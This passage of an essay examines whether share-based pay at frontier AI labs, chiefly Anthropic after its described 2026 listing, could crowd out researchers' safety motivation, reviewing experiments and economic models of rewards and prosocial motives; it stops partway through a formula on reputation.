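# Do Commercial Incentives Crowd Out Safety Motivation Among AI Researchers?

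## How AI labs pay researchers, and five ways pay could weaken safety

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, and the AI groups inside Meta (owner of Facebook). Their researchers work on making models more capable, safer, or both. Safety work includes testing whether a model will help carry out a cyberattack, looking for signs that it deceives users, and judging whether the test results are good enough to release the model. Many safety researchers, and a good number of the people who build the models, believe that advanced AI could do enormous harm.

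The labs pay these researchers largely in shares. Shares tend to gain value when a company sells more and releases better models sooner, and they can lose value when it holds a model back. A researcher who suspects that a model is dangerous may therefore lose money by persuading colleagues to hold it back. Auditors and doctors have long faced similar conflicts, but AI labs are unusual in that some of their researchers took the job to prevent the harm that their pay might tempt them to overlook.

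Safety motivation is a researcher's wish to prevent serious harm from AI for its own sake, not for pay. It is a prosocial motive, meaning a wish to benefit others or do what is right. Psychologists also study intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting or worthwhile in itself. A researcher can have either motive without the other. One may love working out what happens inside a neural network but think little about catastrophe, while another may find safety testing tedious but do it for fear of what an untested model might do. Money could affect these two researchers differently, and most of the classic experiments on pay and motivation concern the first kind.

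The effect also matters more in some jobs than in others. If a risk evaluator, an employee who helps judge whether a model is safe to train or release, stops worrying about AI, the lab may release a dangerous model. The same change in an engineer who maintains the billing system would matter little.

### Shares, vesting and the right to sell

Equity is pay in the form of company shares or rights to shares, so its value moves with the company's. It usually comes in one of two forms. A stock option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a price that the company sets when it makes the grant. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share at a later date, with nothing to pay. Options can be worth a great deal to people who joined early. Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion of them at an average price of $2.91, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and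 billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. When the company listed on the stock market at $83 a share, each of those options carried a paper profit of about $80. (In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before listing, it also set out a class of employee voting shares with no economic rights, which add nothing to anyone's wealth.)

Employees gain ownership of their promised shares gradually, through a process called vesting. At American technology companies, vesting commonly takes four years, with a quarter of the shares vesting after the first year and the rest vesting monthly or quarterly. Employees who leave early normally forfeit their unvested shares.

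Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, because there is no open market and employees generally need the company's consent. Labs therefore arrange sales in which outside investors buy stock from employees at an agreed price. These sales help labs keep staff, who have less reason to leave for a higher-paying rival if they can turn some of their shares into cash. Some Anthropic employees had sold part of their holdings privately before the company listed, according to askhoma.pages.dev's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

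A stock-market listing lets employees sell more of their shares, but not all of them at once. A lock-up is a period after a listing in which employees may not sell most of their shares. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, and its lock-up loosens in stages. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, reported that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and that another 35% becomes eligible after the company reports its earnings for 2026. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the first 10% at up to 315 million shares, including those held by directors, former staff and consultants. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) lists four more dates on which holders may be able to sell other restricted shares.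 Counting from the date of the prospectus, these are days 27, 48, 62 and 76, and the last of them is 2 February 2027. More shares then become eligible after each earnings report until every holder can sell all their shares.

In early December 2026, an Anthropic researcher who has sold as many shares as the staged limits allow still holds roughly nine-tenths of what she had on listing day. If she thinks the shares are overvalued, or dislikes having money at stake in her own safety judgements, she can do little about it for now.

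### How much money is at stake

Most newspapers reported that Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees had a combined wealth of $232 billion at the listing price, or about $44 million each. If that total includes the company's seven founders, their wealth distorts the average. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the filing that the founders own about 1.69 billion shares between them. At $83 a share, those are worth $140 billion.

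The $232 billion total leaves out the founders. A later article, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026), gives the $44 million as the average for staff who are not founders. It values the shares of employees and founders together at roughly $433 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. At that price, the $232 billion becomes about $272 billion and the founders' shares are worth about $164 billion. These add up to $436 billion, which is within 1% of the published sum.

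Besides the 1.8 billion options, Cameron counted over 1.1 billion other share awards in the company's filing. At $83 a share, minus the exercise price of the options, the awards are together worth about $235 billion. This is so close to the $232 billion estimate that the estimate probably includes all outstanding awards, vested or not. If so, employees would forfeit a good part of the $44 million by resigning.

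Even without the founders, the mean is a poor guide to what a typical researcher holds. Hill, a firm that tracks shares in private companies, estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million, 2,800 more than $10 million and around 600 more than $100 million, according to Firoz (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires*. Just over half of the 5,300 employees therefore hold more than $10 million, which puts the median a little above that, at less than a quarter of the mean. The 2,500 or so employees with less than $10 million can hold at most about $23 billion between them, a tenth of the total.

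These people differ mostly in when they joined. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five current employees joined after that. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that "being early is more important, in terms of a financial outcome, than being senior". Investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share in the spring of 2026, and a $1 million grant at that price was worth about $1.4 million at the listing, a far smaller return than on an option at $2.91. Hill's figures cover administrative staff as well as scientists, so the company median is only a rough guide to the median for researchers.

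All of these numbers are rough. Their order of magnitude is probably right, but the second digit means very little. According to The Daily Signal's *Millionaires and Billionaires Are Blooming Like Red Roses*, Hill expected in mid-2026 that the listing would produce 50 people with $100 million or more. By November its count was 598. The share price rose about 41% between the spring funding round and the listing, which can hardly explain a twelvefold increase.

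Comparable figures for the other labs are less complete. An article on besthub.dev repeats a reported figure of $1.5 million in equity pay per OpenAI employee in 2025, about thirty times the average grant at large technology companies in the year before they listed. That figure covers one year, whereas Anthropic's $44 million is equity that built up over several years and then multiplied in price, so the two don't show that OpenAI pays less. Four years at OpenAI's rate would come to $6 million before any change in the value of the shares. OpenAI is still private, so its staff depend for now on share sales that the company arranges. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave 2027 as the expected year of its listing.

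At Google DeepMind and Meta, the type of stock researchers receive matters more here than their average pay. Google DeepMind's researchers receive stock in Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta's receive stock in Meta. Both companies have been publicly traded for years, so researchers can generally sell their shares soon after vesting. Both share prices also depend heavily on advertising, so postponing a model would probably affect them less than it would affect the share price of a company that sells little besides AI. The best-known figure for Meta comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. This is a rival's account of a few offers, so it doesn't show what Meta's researchers ordinarily earn.

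### What counts as crowding out

Economists and psychologists use "crowding out" to mean that a reward or penalty weakens the intrinsic or prosocial motive it was added to. "Crowding in" means that a reward strengthens such a motive. People often use "crowding out" more broadly, for any case in which financial incentives override safety.

Suppose a researcher spends ten hours a week checking models for dangerous behaviour, simply because she thinks it is important. Her lab then introduces a bonus for each completed check, and her hours rise to twelve. A year later the lab drops the bonus, and her hours fall to six. If nothing else changed in that year, her original concern now supports six hours of work instead of ten, and the bonus was responsible for the other six of her twelve hours. This loss of motivation is crowding out, and the rise in her total hours hid it while the bonus lasted.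 If her hours had gone back to ten, the bonus would have been an ordinary incentive that raised her hours without weakening her original motivation.

A strict definition of crowding out also excludes a researcher who cares about safety as much as ever but keeps quiet because she fears losing her shares. The outcome may be just as bad, but the remedy is different, because her lab would need to reduce the financial risk of speaking up rather than revive her concern.

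It is also not obvious that equity is the kind of reward that crowds out other motives. Much of the laboratory evidence concerns contingent rewards, which, like the bonus in the example, depend on doing, finishing or doing well at a particular task. The value of equity depends on how the whole company performs, whether or not a given researcher ran a particular test last week. Applying the laboratory evidence to equity therefore requires further argument.

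### Five mechanisms, and one quiet team

Crowding out is one of at least five ways that pay could weaken safety at a lab, and each leaves somewhat different evidence.

- Loss of the motive. The researcher comes to care less about preventing harm. She drops the safety work that nobody rewards, and does not take it up again when the money stops. This is crowding out in the strict sense, provided that the pay caused the change.
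- Biased judgement. She cares as much as before but concludes too easily that the model is safe. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning: reaching the belief that suits one's interest while feeling impartial. Its sign would be that employees with shares read the same test results more favourably than equally expert outsiders with none.
- Silence. She cares, she sees the danger, and she holds back her voice, meaning that she does not raise the concern inside the company or in public. Anonymous surveys would then look gloomier than the minutes of meetings, and criticism would pick up once people had left or sold.
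- Selection. Nobody's mind changes, but the workforce does, through who applies, who gets hired, who stays and who leaves. The average level of concern falls while each person's stays put. Anthropic seems alert to this one: it has asked candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, as Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported.
- Displacement. Motives are unchanged, and safety work loses time, staff or computing power to commercial work. The traces are in budgets and calendars: shorter testing periods, safety researchers on loan to product teams, experiments waiting for chips.

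These five effects are hard to tell apart from outside a lab. Suppose a safety team objected to four releases in one year and none in the next. Its members may have stopped caring, persuaded themselves that the new models are fine, or decided that objecting was bad for their careers and savings. The two people who used to write the objections may have resigned. Or the team may have had three days for tests that used to take three weeks, and found nothing because it had too little time to look. The change could also be innocent, if the models improved or engineers began fixing problems before anyone needed to object.

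Outsiders can rarely make the comparisons needed to tell these five effects apart. Following the same researchers over several years would show whether their motivation changed or the staff did. Giving the same evidence to people with and without company shares would test whether ownership biases their judgment. Confidential interviews would reveal concerns that researchers keep to themselves at work, but only if they trusted the confidentiality. Records of staff time and computing power would show whether other work was displacing safety research, and they are probably the easiest evidence to audit because companies already keep them.

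The mechanisms can also worsen one another. When a worried researcher resigns, the immediate effect is selection, but those who stay have also lost an ally and may find it harder to object. A team without the computing power to run a decisive experiment has weaker evidence, which is easier to interpret wishfully. So a lab could have all five problems even if nobody there had consciously traded safety for money.

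### What a researcher stands to lose by speaking up

Biased judgement and silence both depend on how much money is really at risk. Exposure is the money an employee stands to lose if a safety decision lowers the share price. For someone wondering whether to speak up, a rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

exposure = value of the shares × chance that speaking up changes the decision × fall in the price that follows

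Suppose a researcher holds $5 million in shares, about half the median Anthropic employee's holding. She thinks a new model needs another two months of testing and puts her chance of persuading the company at one in ten. How far a delay would lower the share price can only be guessed, but the response to ordinary bad news gives a rough scale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that prediction markets lowered the company's implied value by about 4% when its third-quarter figures showed slower growth. If a delay had the same effect, her expected loss from arguing for it would be $5 million × 0.10 × 0.04, or $20,000. That is a significant sum, but it is 0.4% of her holding, and the shares fell 9% on their second day of trading, from $97.17 to $88.30.

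A company-wide halt, in which the lab stops training new models until it can show that they are safe, could lower the company's value much more, because that value rests mostly on models that do not exist yet. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI faster, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also estimates that the company has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and a halt might not cancel those bills. The 50% fall used here is an assumption and may be too small. The table applies both falls to the same $5 million.

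| Chance that speaking up changes the decision | Release delay (price falls 4%) | Company-wide halt (price falls 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,000 | $25,000 |
| 10% | $20,000 | $250,000 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $1,250,000 |

The answer depends at least as much on influence as on wealth. One researcher among thousands has very little chance of stopping a company. If she has a one-in-ten chance of delaying a release and less than a 1-in-125 chance of stopping the company, her expected loss is larger from the delay. A senior risk evaluator whose signature the company needs is in the bottom row and has a severe conflict of interest. So under a policy that treats all employees alike, most of the effort would go toward people whose exposure is slight.

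It is also uncertain whether the share price would fall or rise. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The shares rose, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If investors welcome a delay, someone who argues for one has zero or negative exposure, so her shares give her no reason to keep quiet. One day's trading is thin evidence, especially since the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also used the essay announcing the delay to call for regulation that would slow his competitors, which may have affected the price. The rise also isn't evidence of how investors would react to a halt, which they had no reason to price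 in. Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the essay, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that it could build AI safely.

The simple formula leaves out several things. One is that staying silent can also lose the researcher money, because a dangerous model may cause an accident that lowers the share price. Suppose that releasing the model early carries a 5% chance of an incident that would cut the price by 30%. The expected loss is 1.5%, so the net cost of the delay is 2.5% rather than 4%, and the researcher's exposure drops from $20,000 to $12,500. If an accident is likely enough, her exposure turns negative, and she gains financially from the delay that her safety motivation favors. This is the best argument for paying safety staff in shares. It applies only to harms that would affect the share price while she still owns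 the stock, not to harms that fall on strangers or arrive ten years later.

Shares she plans to donate may not count toward the total, or may influence her just as much if she cares about the charity. Anthropic matches some employee donations of stock, which raises the amount at stake for the charity. She also risks retaliation for objecting, whether or not anyone takes her advice. If $2 million of her $5 million has not vested, and she thinks there is a 5% chance she will lose her job for objecting, her expected loss is $100,000, five times what she stands to lose from the delay.

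The formula also leaves out her colleagues' losses. If the delay goes ahead and the share price falls by 4%, she loses $200,000 and Anthropic's employees together lose about $9 billion. A halt that cut the price by 50% would cost the staff $116 billion. Her own stake may be small enough to ignore, but she has to raise her concern in front of colleagues who may have far more to lose.

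## When rewards reduce interest in a task

The idea that pay can weaken a person's own interest in a task comes from psychology laboratories. Around 1970, most psychologists assumed that reward and interest add together, so people paid for something they enjoy would do more of it, then return to their old level when the pay stopped. Edward Deci, an American social psychologist, suspected that they would drop below that level.

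### Deci's puzzle experiment

*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes how Deci tested this on 24 people. Each came to the laboratory on three days to work on Soma, a puzzle that involves fitting blocks together to match a drawing. Halfway through the first session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on the pretext of choosing more materials. The participants could carry on with the puzzles, read a magazine or do whatever they liked, while an observer secretly timed how long each kept working on the puzzles. They had nothing to gain and thought nobody was watching, so Deci took this free-choice time as a measure of intrinsic motivation.

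In the second session he offered one group $1 for each puzzle they solved and told the other group nothing about money. In the third he told the first group that the budget had run out, then again timed how long everyone spent on the puzzles during the break. Both groups spent less time on them than they had at the start, but the drop was much larger in the paid group.

The difference was only marginally significant, so it could well have been due to chance. Deci (1971), in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, wrote only that motivation "tended to decrease". Explanations unrelated to interest are also possible. People who earned a dollar a puzzle may have worked harder in the second session and tired of Soma, or they may have resented losing the money. Calder (1975), in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, listed problems with the method.

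Deci also tested the idea at a college newspaper, which is closer to a real job. Two teams of four people wrote headlines on separate shifts. He paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks, then said the funds had run out. Over the following weeks, the other team kept getting faster, while the team that had lost its bonus barely improved and tended to miss more shifts. Speed is an odd measure of interest, though, and with only one team in each condition, any other difference between the teams could explain the different results.

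In another experiment he replaced the dollar with praise. For instance, he told people who failed to finish a puzzle that it was very difficult and that they had been doing well. Free-choice time did not decline in the group that heard praise, but it did in the group that heard none.

Two later findings are more relevant to company shares. In 1972 Deci reported that people stayed interested in puzzles when their payment did not depend on solving them. The next year Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found that young children who expected a reward for drawing with felt pens later drew less in their free time than those who expected no reward.

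### How large the effect is

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, pooled 128 studies and sorted the rewards by what people had to do to get them. Rewards for working on a task at all reduced free-choice motivation by d = -0.40, rewards for finishing it by d = -0.36, and rewards for doing it well by d = -0.28. The statistic d expresses the gap between two groups in units of the ordinary variation among people:

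d = (average of rewarded group − average of unrewarded group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people who never receive a reward spend an average of 240 seconds of the eight-minute break on puzzles, with a standard deviation of 120 seconds. An effect of -0.40 means that the rewarded group averages 48 seconds less, or 192 seconds. If the times follow a bell curve, about 66% of the unrewarded people spend longer on the puzzles than the average rewarded person. But if you pick one person at random from each group, the rewarded person will still have spent longer about 39% of the time. An effect of this size matters across a whole workforce, but it would be very hard to spot in any one colleague.

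Some researchers disputed that rewards generally do harm. Judy Cameron and W. David Pierce pooled about 100 studies in 1994 and found no general loss of intrinsic motivation. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, Cameron and Pierce (1996) defended that result and argued that rewards do harm only under narrow, easily avoided conditions. Eisenberger and Cameron reached the same conclusion in *Detrimental Effects of Reward* after reviewing 25 years of research on interest and creativity. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) replied in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* that the 1994 analysis was "seriously flawed".

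One of their complaints was that Cameron and Pierce had averaged dull tasks in with interesting ones. People have little interest in a dull task for a reward to reduce, so including dull tasks pulls the average effect towards zero. A headteacher who wants to know whether prizes do harm over an ordinary school day should count the dull tasks, but the interesting tasks are a better guide to how rewards affect a researcher who already cares about her work. Both sides had found some harm, and they disagreed largely about how often the harmful conditions occur in practice.

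*When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023), a doctoral thesis from the University of Turku in Finland, pooled 142 randomised laboratory experiments on the same question. Its results for free-choice behaviour are close to those of the 1999 analysis, though the two analyses presumably share many experiments and so are not independent.

| What people received | 1999 meta-analysis (d) | 2023 meta-analysis (d) |
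|---|---|---|
| Reward for working on the task | -0.40 | -0.42 |
| Reward for finishing it | -0.36 | -0.48 |
| Reward for doing it well | -0.28 | -0.24 |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Lehtivuori also found that some rewards did not noticeably reduce interest. Unexpected rewards made almost no difference (d = -0.04). Rewards that did not depend on doing a specific task had a slightly positive effect (d = 0.10), too small to distinguish from zero.

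Rewards change people's self-reported interest much less than they change behavior. In the 1999 analysis, rewards for working on a task or finishing it lowered self-reported interest by only about 0.15 to 0.17. In Lehtivuori's analysis, rewards for doing well slightly raised it. Perhaps people don't notice that their interest has faded, or free-choice time falls for some other reason, such as fatigue or annoyance. If people don't notice, asking AI researchers whether they still care about safety would be a poor way to detect a change.

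### Why a reward might spoil a task

Deci's explanation grew into self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel competent, close to others and in charge of their own actions. The theory calls this last need autonomy. Someone who solves puzzles for fun feels that she is choosing to do it. If she is paid a dollar for each puzzle, she starts to see the money as her reason for solving them, and she loses that reason when the payments stop. A surprise reward can't have this effect, because it arrives after she has already acted for her own reasons. Praise shows her that she is good at the task without seeming to control her. A reward for doing well does control her, but it also shows her that she is competent, which may be why it does the least damage of the three rewards in the table.

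In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole give an explanation that doesn't depend on a need for autonomy. They argue that people infer what a task is like from the reward offered for it. A teenager offered $20 to feed a neighbour's cat thinks about the money, but one offered $500 starts to wonder whether the cat is hard to handle.

In their notation, V is what success is worth to the worker, b is a bonus for success, θ is the chance that effort leads to success, and c is the cost of the effort, including how unpleasant the task is. A worker who knows all of these makes the effort if

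θ(V + b) ≥ c

and a bonus can only encourage her. But suppose that the employer knows c and the worker has only a rough impression of it. She has to estimate the cost, and the size of the bonus is part of her evidence. If ĉ(b) is her estimate once she has seen the offer, she makes the effort if

θ(V + b) ≥ ĉ(b)

and the bonus now raises both sides. An employer who knows that the task is unpleasant will worry that the worker has got wind of it, and will offer more to make up for that. A worker who understands this takes a generous bonus as a warning.

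A made-up example illustrates how this could produce the pattern Deci was looking for. Let θ be 0.5 and V be 100, so that the task is worth 50 to the worker without a bonus. She estimates its cost at 40, so she would do it for nothing. Her employer then offers a bonus of 20. The task is now worth 60 to her, but the offer makes her suspicious, and she raises her estimate of the cost to 55. She still does the work. When the bonus ends, the task is worth 50 again, but she still believes it costs 55, so she stops.

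Bénabou and Tirole argue that a bonus can put a worker off a task before she does it and learns how hard or unpleasant it really is. They add that she may also infer from the bonus how likely she is to succeed or how much she will eventually gain, and that she may not be able to check these for a long time. Safety research fits this description fairly well, since a researcher who builds a test for deception in AI models may not know for years whether it was worth building.

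In this model, a reward can backfire only if the employer knows something about the task or the worker's talent that the worker doesn't, which is more likely in a new occupation than in a standardised job. The employer must also be more willing to offer the reward when that information is discouraging. If a manager gives bonuses mainly to people she thinks highly of, they learn from the bonus that she rates them well, which increases their intrinsic motivation.

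The two explanations lead to different predictions for experienced workers. Someone who has run the same safety test fifty times already knows how tedious it is, so she learns nothing new about it from being offered a bonus, but she may still dislike feeling controlled. Deci's participants also knew their task, because they had spent a whole session on the puzzles before anyone mentioned money. His result, if it was real, therefore fits the loss-of-autonomy explanation better.

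### Small experiments and real jobs

Most of the experiments behind these averages were small. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce, in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, reviewed more than 100 earlier tests and criticized the typical study for reporting only some of the possible measures of performance, which can hide conflicting results. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, report that the median experiment in their survey had 15 people in each condition. With two groups of 15, a difference has to reach about d = 0.75 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.40, fewer than one such experiment in five would detect it, and those that did would greatly exaggerate it. Journals tend to prefer significant results, and according to Cala and colleagues none of the psychology meta-analyses had corrected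 for that preference. The figures in the table are therefore probably too large, by an unknown amount.

Esteves-Sorenson and Broce also ran a field experiment using a task people enjoy, tasting and rating cookies. They recruited students who were willing to do it for free. As in Deci's design, some students received money in the first session and unexpectedly got none in the second. The researchers found no evidence of crowding out. This single experiment doesn't overturn the dozens that used puzzles, but it applied the standard design to a task that should have been vulnerable to crowding out.

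Cala and colleagues tested whether financial incentives improve performance, using 1,568 estimates from 44 studies in the economics literature and correcting them for publication bias. In its simplest form, the correction relies on the fact that an imprecise study needs a large estimate to reach statistical significance. If the least precise studies report the largest effects, selective publication is the likely cause, and extending the trend to a perfectly precise study gives a corrected estimate. The corrected effect was about zero in field experiments and a tiny correlation of 0.07 in laboratory experiments.

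This result gives managers reason to doubt bonuses, but it is weaker evidence about crowding out than it seems, because the studies mostly measured performance, not motivation. An average effect of zero could mean that the money did nothing. It could also mean that the money increased effort but reduced interest enough to roughly cancel the gain, in which case crowding out would not show up in average performance. Cala and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that thinking about a reward distracts people from the work.

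The kind of work also matters. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) pooled 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport, covering 212,468 people. Intrinsic motivation better predicted how well people did a task, while incentives better predicted how much of it they did. If a lab's researchers lost interest in safety work, the quality of their checks would probably suffer before the number completed did. For example, they might be less likely to notice that a model had behaved oddly and investigate why.

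Cerasoli and colleagues also found that intrinsic motivation predicted performance less well when rewards depended directly on performance, as a sales commission does, and better when the link was loose, as with a salary. They call this a kind of crowding out, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the rewards reduced intrinsic motivation, which is crowding out in the strict sense. If a large commission gets everyone to work hard, people who find the task boring will perform as well as those who enjoy it, even if the commission hasn't reduced anyone's enjoyment.

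Rewards appear to do less harm to motivation in ordinary jobs than in laboratory experiments. Lehtivuori pooled 42 samples of employees and found that people with higher base salaries reported slightly more intrinsic motivation (r = 0.19). For performance pay, the average correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, and results varied greatly between studies. Where employees felt that performance pay was meant to control them, the correlation was weakly negative, at -0.10. These are correlations between self-reports, and interesting jobs may simply pay better. The bias could also run the other way. Bénabou and Tirole point out that employers may offer the strongest incentives where people would otherwise be least willing to work, which makes the incentives look harmful even when they help.

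### From puzzles to company shares

Like the rewards that reduced interest in the laboratory, company shares are tangible and expected, but they don't depend on any one task. In Lehtivuori's results, rewards that didn't depend on a task caused no measurable loss of interest, and base salary, the closest equivalent in an ordinary job, was associated with slightly higher motivation. On this evidence, a standard equity grant shouldn't make a safety researcher less interested in her work.

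Share grants can come closer to the kind of reward that reduces interest. If a lab gives extra shares for good performance reviews, and good reviews go to people who ship models on time, then the shares reward shipping. But the effect found in experiments is a loss of interest in the rewarded task. Deci's experiment found that paying people to solve puzzles reduced their interest in the puzzles, and there is no reason to think it reduced their interest in the magazines they could read instead. Taken literally, the finding implies that researchers who earn shares by shipping models will lose some of their enthusiasm for shipping models. Their interest in safety could also fall if they see shipping and safety as one job, since Bénabou and Tirole expect what people learn from a reward about one task to affect their interest in related tasks. That argument takes more steps, however, and nobody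 has tested it in an AI lab. A bonus for each safety test would be much closer to Deci's payment for each puzzle, because it would reward the safety work directly.

The signalling account also gives little reason to worry. A lab that grants shares to almost all its staff, including accountants, tells its researchers little about how pleasant or worthwhile safety work is. A researcher who receives an unusually large grant will probably take it as a sign that the lab rates her highly. Bénabou and Tirole show that an employer can sometimes express confidence in a worker by raising her fixed pay and lowering her performance pay.

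The difference in sums makes the comparison uncertain. Deci's dollar would be worth about $8 today, and the median Anthropic employee holds a little over $10 million in shares. No experiment has offered a reward close to that size. A fortune might feel controlling even if it depends on no particular task, especially while part of it has yet to vest. It might also feel freeing, because someone who never needs another salary can work on whatever she finds worthwhile. The laboratory effect also appears only after the reward has stopped, whereas most of Anthropic's staff cannot yet sell most of their shares.

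The puzzle experiments also measured enjoyment. A researcher who finds safety testing dull, and does it only because she fears a catastrophe, has no enjoyment for a reward to reduce. If money changes her behaviour, it must do so by affecting her sense of what she owes other people, and measuring how long people choose to play with a puzzle provides almost no evidence about that.

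## When payment weakens moral and civic motives

People who give blood, collect for charity or agree to live near a nuclear-waste site usually do it because they think they should. Economists have studied what happens when somebody offers to pay them, and their results apply more closely to safety motivation than those of the puzzle experiments.

The argument began with *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued for relying on unpaid blood donors. He thought that payment would weaken the spirit of giving and attract people with a reason to hide their illnesses. He worried about the quality of blood and about waste at least as much as about supply, though economists often cite him as predicting that payment would reduce supply. Few economists believed him at the time, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social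 Preferences*, grant that they had good reasons. There was little hard evidence in 1970 that moral motives had much influence on behaviour, and even less that payment could weaken them.

### Offers and fines that backfired

In 1997 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee published survey results on whether Swiss residents would accept a nuclear-waste site in their community. Of 305 people in one survey, 50.8% said yes, but only 24.6% did once the question included compensation. In another survey, of 206 people, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). The size of the payment made no difference.

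Nobody in the survey had to live beside the waste, so these answers may not predict what people would do. Residents may also have taken the offer as a warning, like the teenager who is offered $500 to feed a cat. In that case the money changed their beliefs about the site and may not have weakened their sense of duty. A larger offer should then have alarmed them more, but it was also harder to refuse, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

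The best-known field study is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which tested a fine at private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents had to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind if they were late. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late pick-ups at ten centres for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) for delays of more than ten minutes. The average at these six rose from 8 late pick-ups a week before the fine to 16 while it was in force, and was almost 19 in the four weeks after it ended. At the four centres without a fine, the average gradually fell from 10 to 8.

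Parents may have held back at first out of consideration for a teacher who was doing them a favour, then bought as much of the favour as they wanted once it had a price. This usual interpretation makes the study a case of crowding out. Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation that needs no moral motive. The contract didn't cover lateness, so parents had some reason to fear that a centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expelling the child. When the fine arrived, they learned that the worst outcome was a bill for $2.70. They still knew this after the fine ended, which would explain why lateness stayed high. The data don't show which explanation is right.

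An AI lab could run into both problems. If it cut a team's bonus slightly for skipping a safety test, the team might conclude that it was allowed to skip tests for a fee and that it would face no harsher penalty.

Small payments seem to do the most harm. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid students a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Students offered an extra tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra, while larger rewards improved performance. When 180 students collected donations from households, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report, those offered a small reward collected the least, those offered a larger one collected more, and unpaid students collected the most. Unlike the IQ test, collecting for charity draws on moral motives, and even the larger payment was too small to make up for whatever motivation the offer had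 removed.

### Paying donors in Gothenburg

For decades almost nobody tested Titmuss's own example, blood donation. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson invited 262 Swedish students who weren't donors to take the health examination that new donors must pass. They randomly assigned the students to three rooms, offering no payment in the first, 50 kronor (about $7) in the second, and in the third a choice between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity.

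The share of people who agreed to the examination was 43% without payment, 33% with payment and 44% with the charity option. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance in a sample of 262. Among women, the shares were 52%, 30% and 53%, and both the drop with payment and the recovery with the charity option were statistically significant. About a third of the men agreed under each condition.

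Mellström and Johannesson hadn't planned to compare men and women, and they warn that their study was too small to do it well. A result that appears in one subgroup after the overall test has failed is weak evidence. They also measured whether people agreed to an examination, not whether they donated. This matters less than it might seem, because 78% of the people who passed the examination at those sessions, three-quarters of whom were from the experiment, gave blood within a year.

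The charity option is the most informative part of the design. Students who took the 50 kronor could have donated it themselves, so the two paid rooms offered much the same financially. If payment had simply weakened the women's wish to help, adding a charity option shouldn't have restored it. But the option let them show that they weren't helping for the money, and 20 of the 26 women who agreed in that room donated their payment. The students sat apart and answered on paper, so they were showing this mainly to the researchers and themselves.

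### How a reward blurs a good deed

Bénabou and Tirole's earlier model concerned what workers learn about a task from the reward for it. In a later one, Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), consider what other people learn about someone who accepts a reward. In slightly simplified notation, a person chooses how much to contribute, a, so as to maximise

(v + m·y)·a − C(a) + α·E(v | a, y) − β·E(m | a, y)

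Here v is how much she cares about the cause, m is how much she cares about money, and y is the payment for each unit she contributes. The term v·a is her intrinsic reason to contribute, and m·y·a is her monetary reason. C(a) is the cost of the effort. The last two terms describe her reputation. E(v | a, y) is other people's estimate of how much she cares about the cause, given what she contributed and was paid, and α is the weight she gives it. E(m | a, y) is their estimate of her love of money, and β is how much she minds looking greedy.

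Suppose that everyone minds their reputation equally. Without a payment, people who contribute more must care more, so an onlooker can work out v from a. With a payment, a large contribution might come from someone who cares a great deal or from someone who wants the money. The onlooker can't tell, and gives only partial credit for caring. If care for the cause and taste for money are unrelated, the credit is

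ρ(y) = 1 ÷ (1 + θ²y²)

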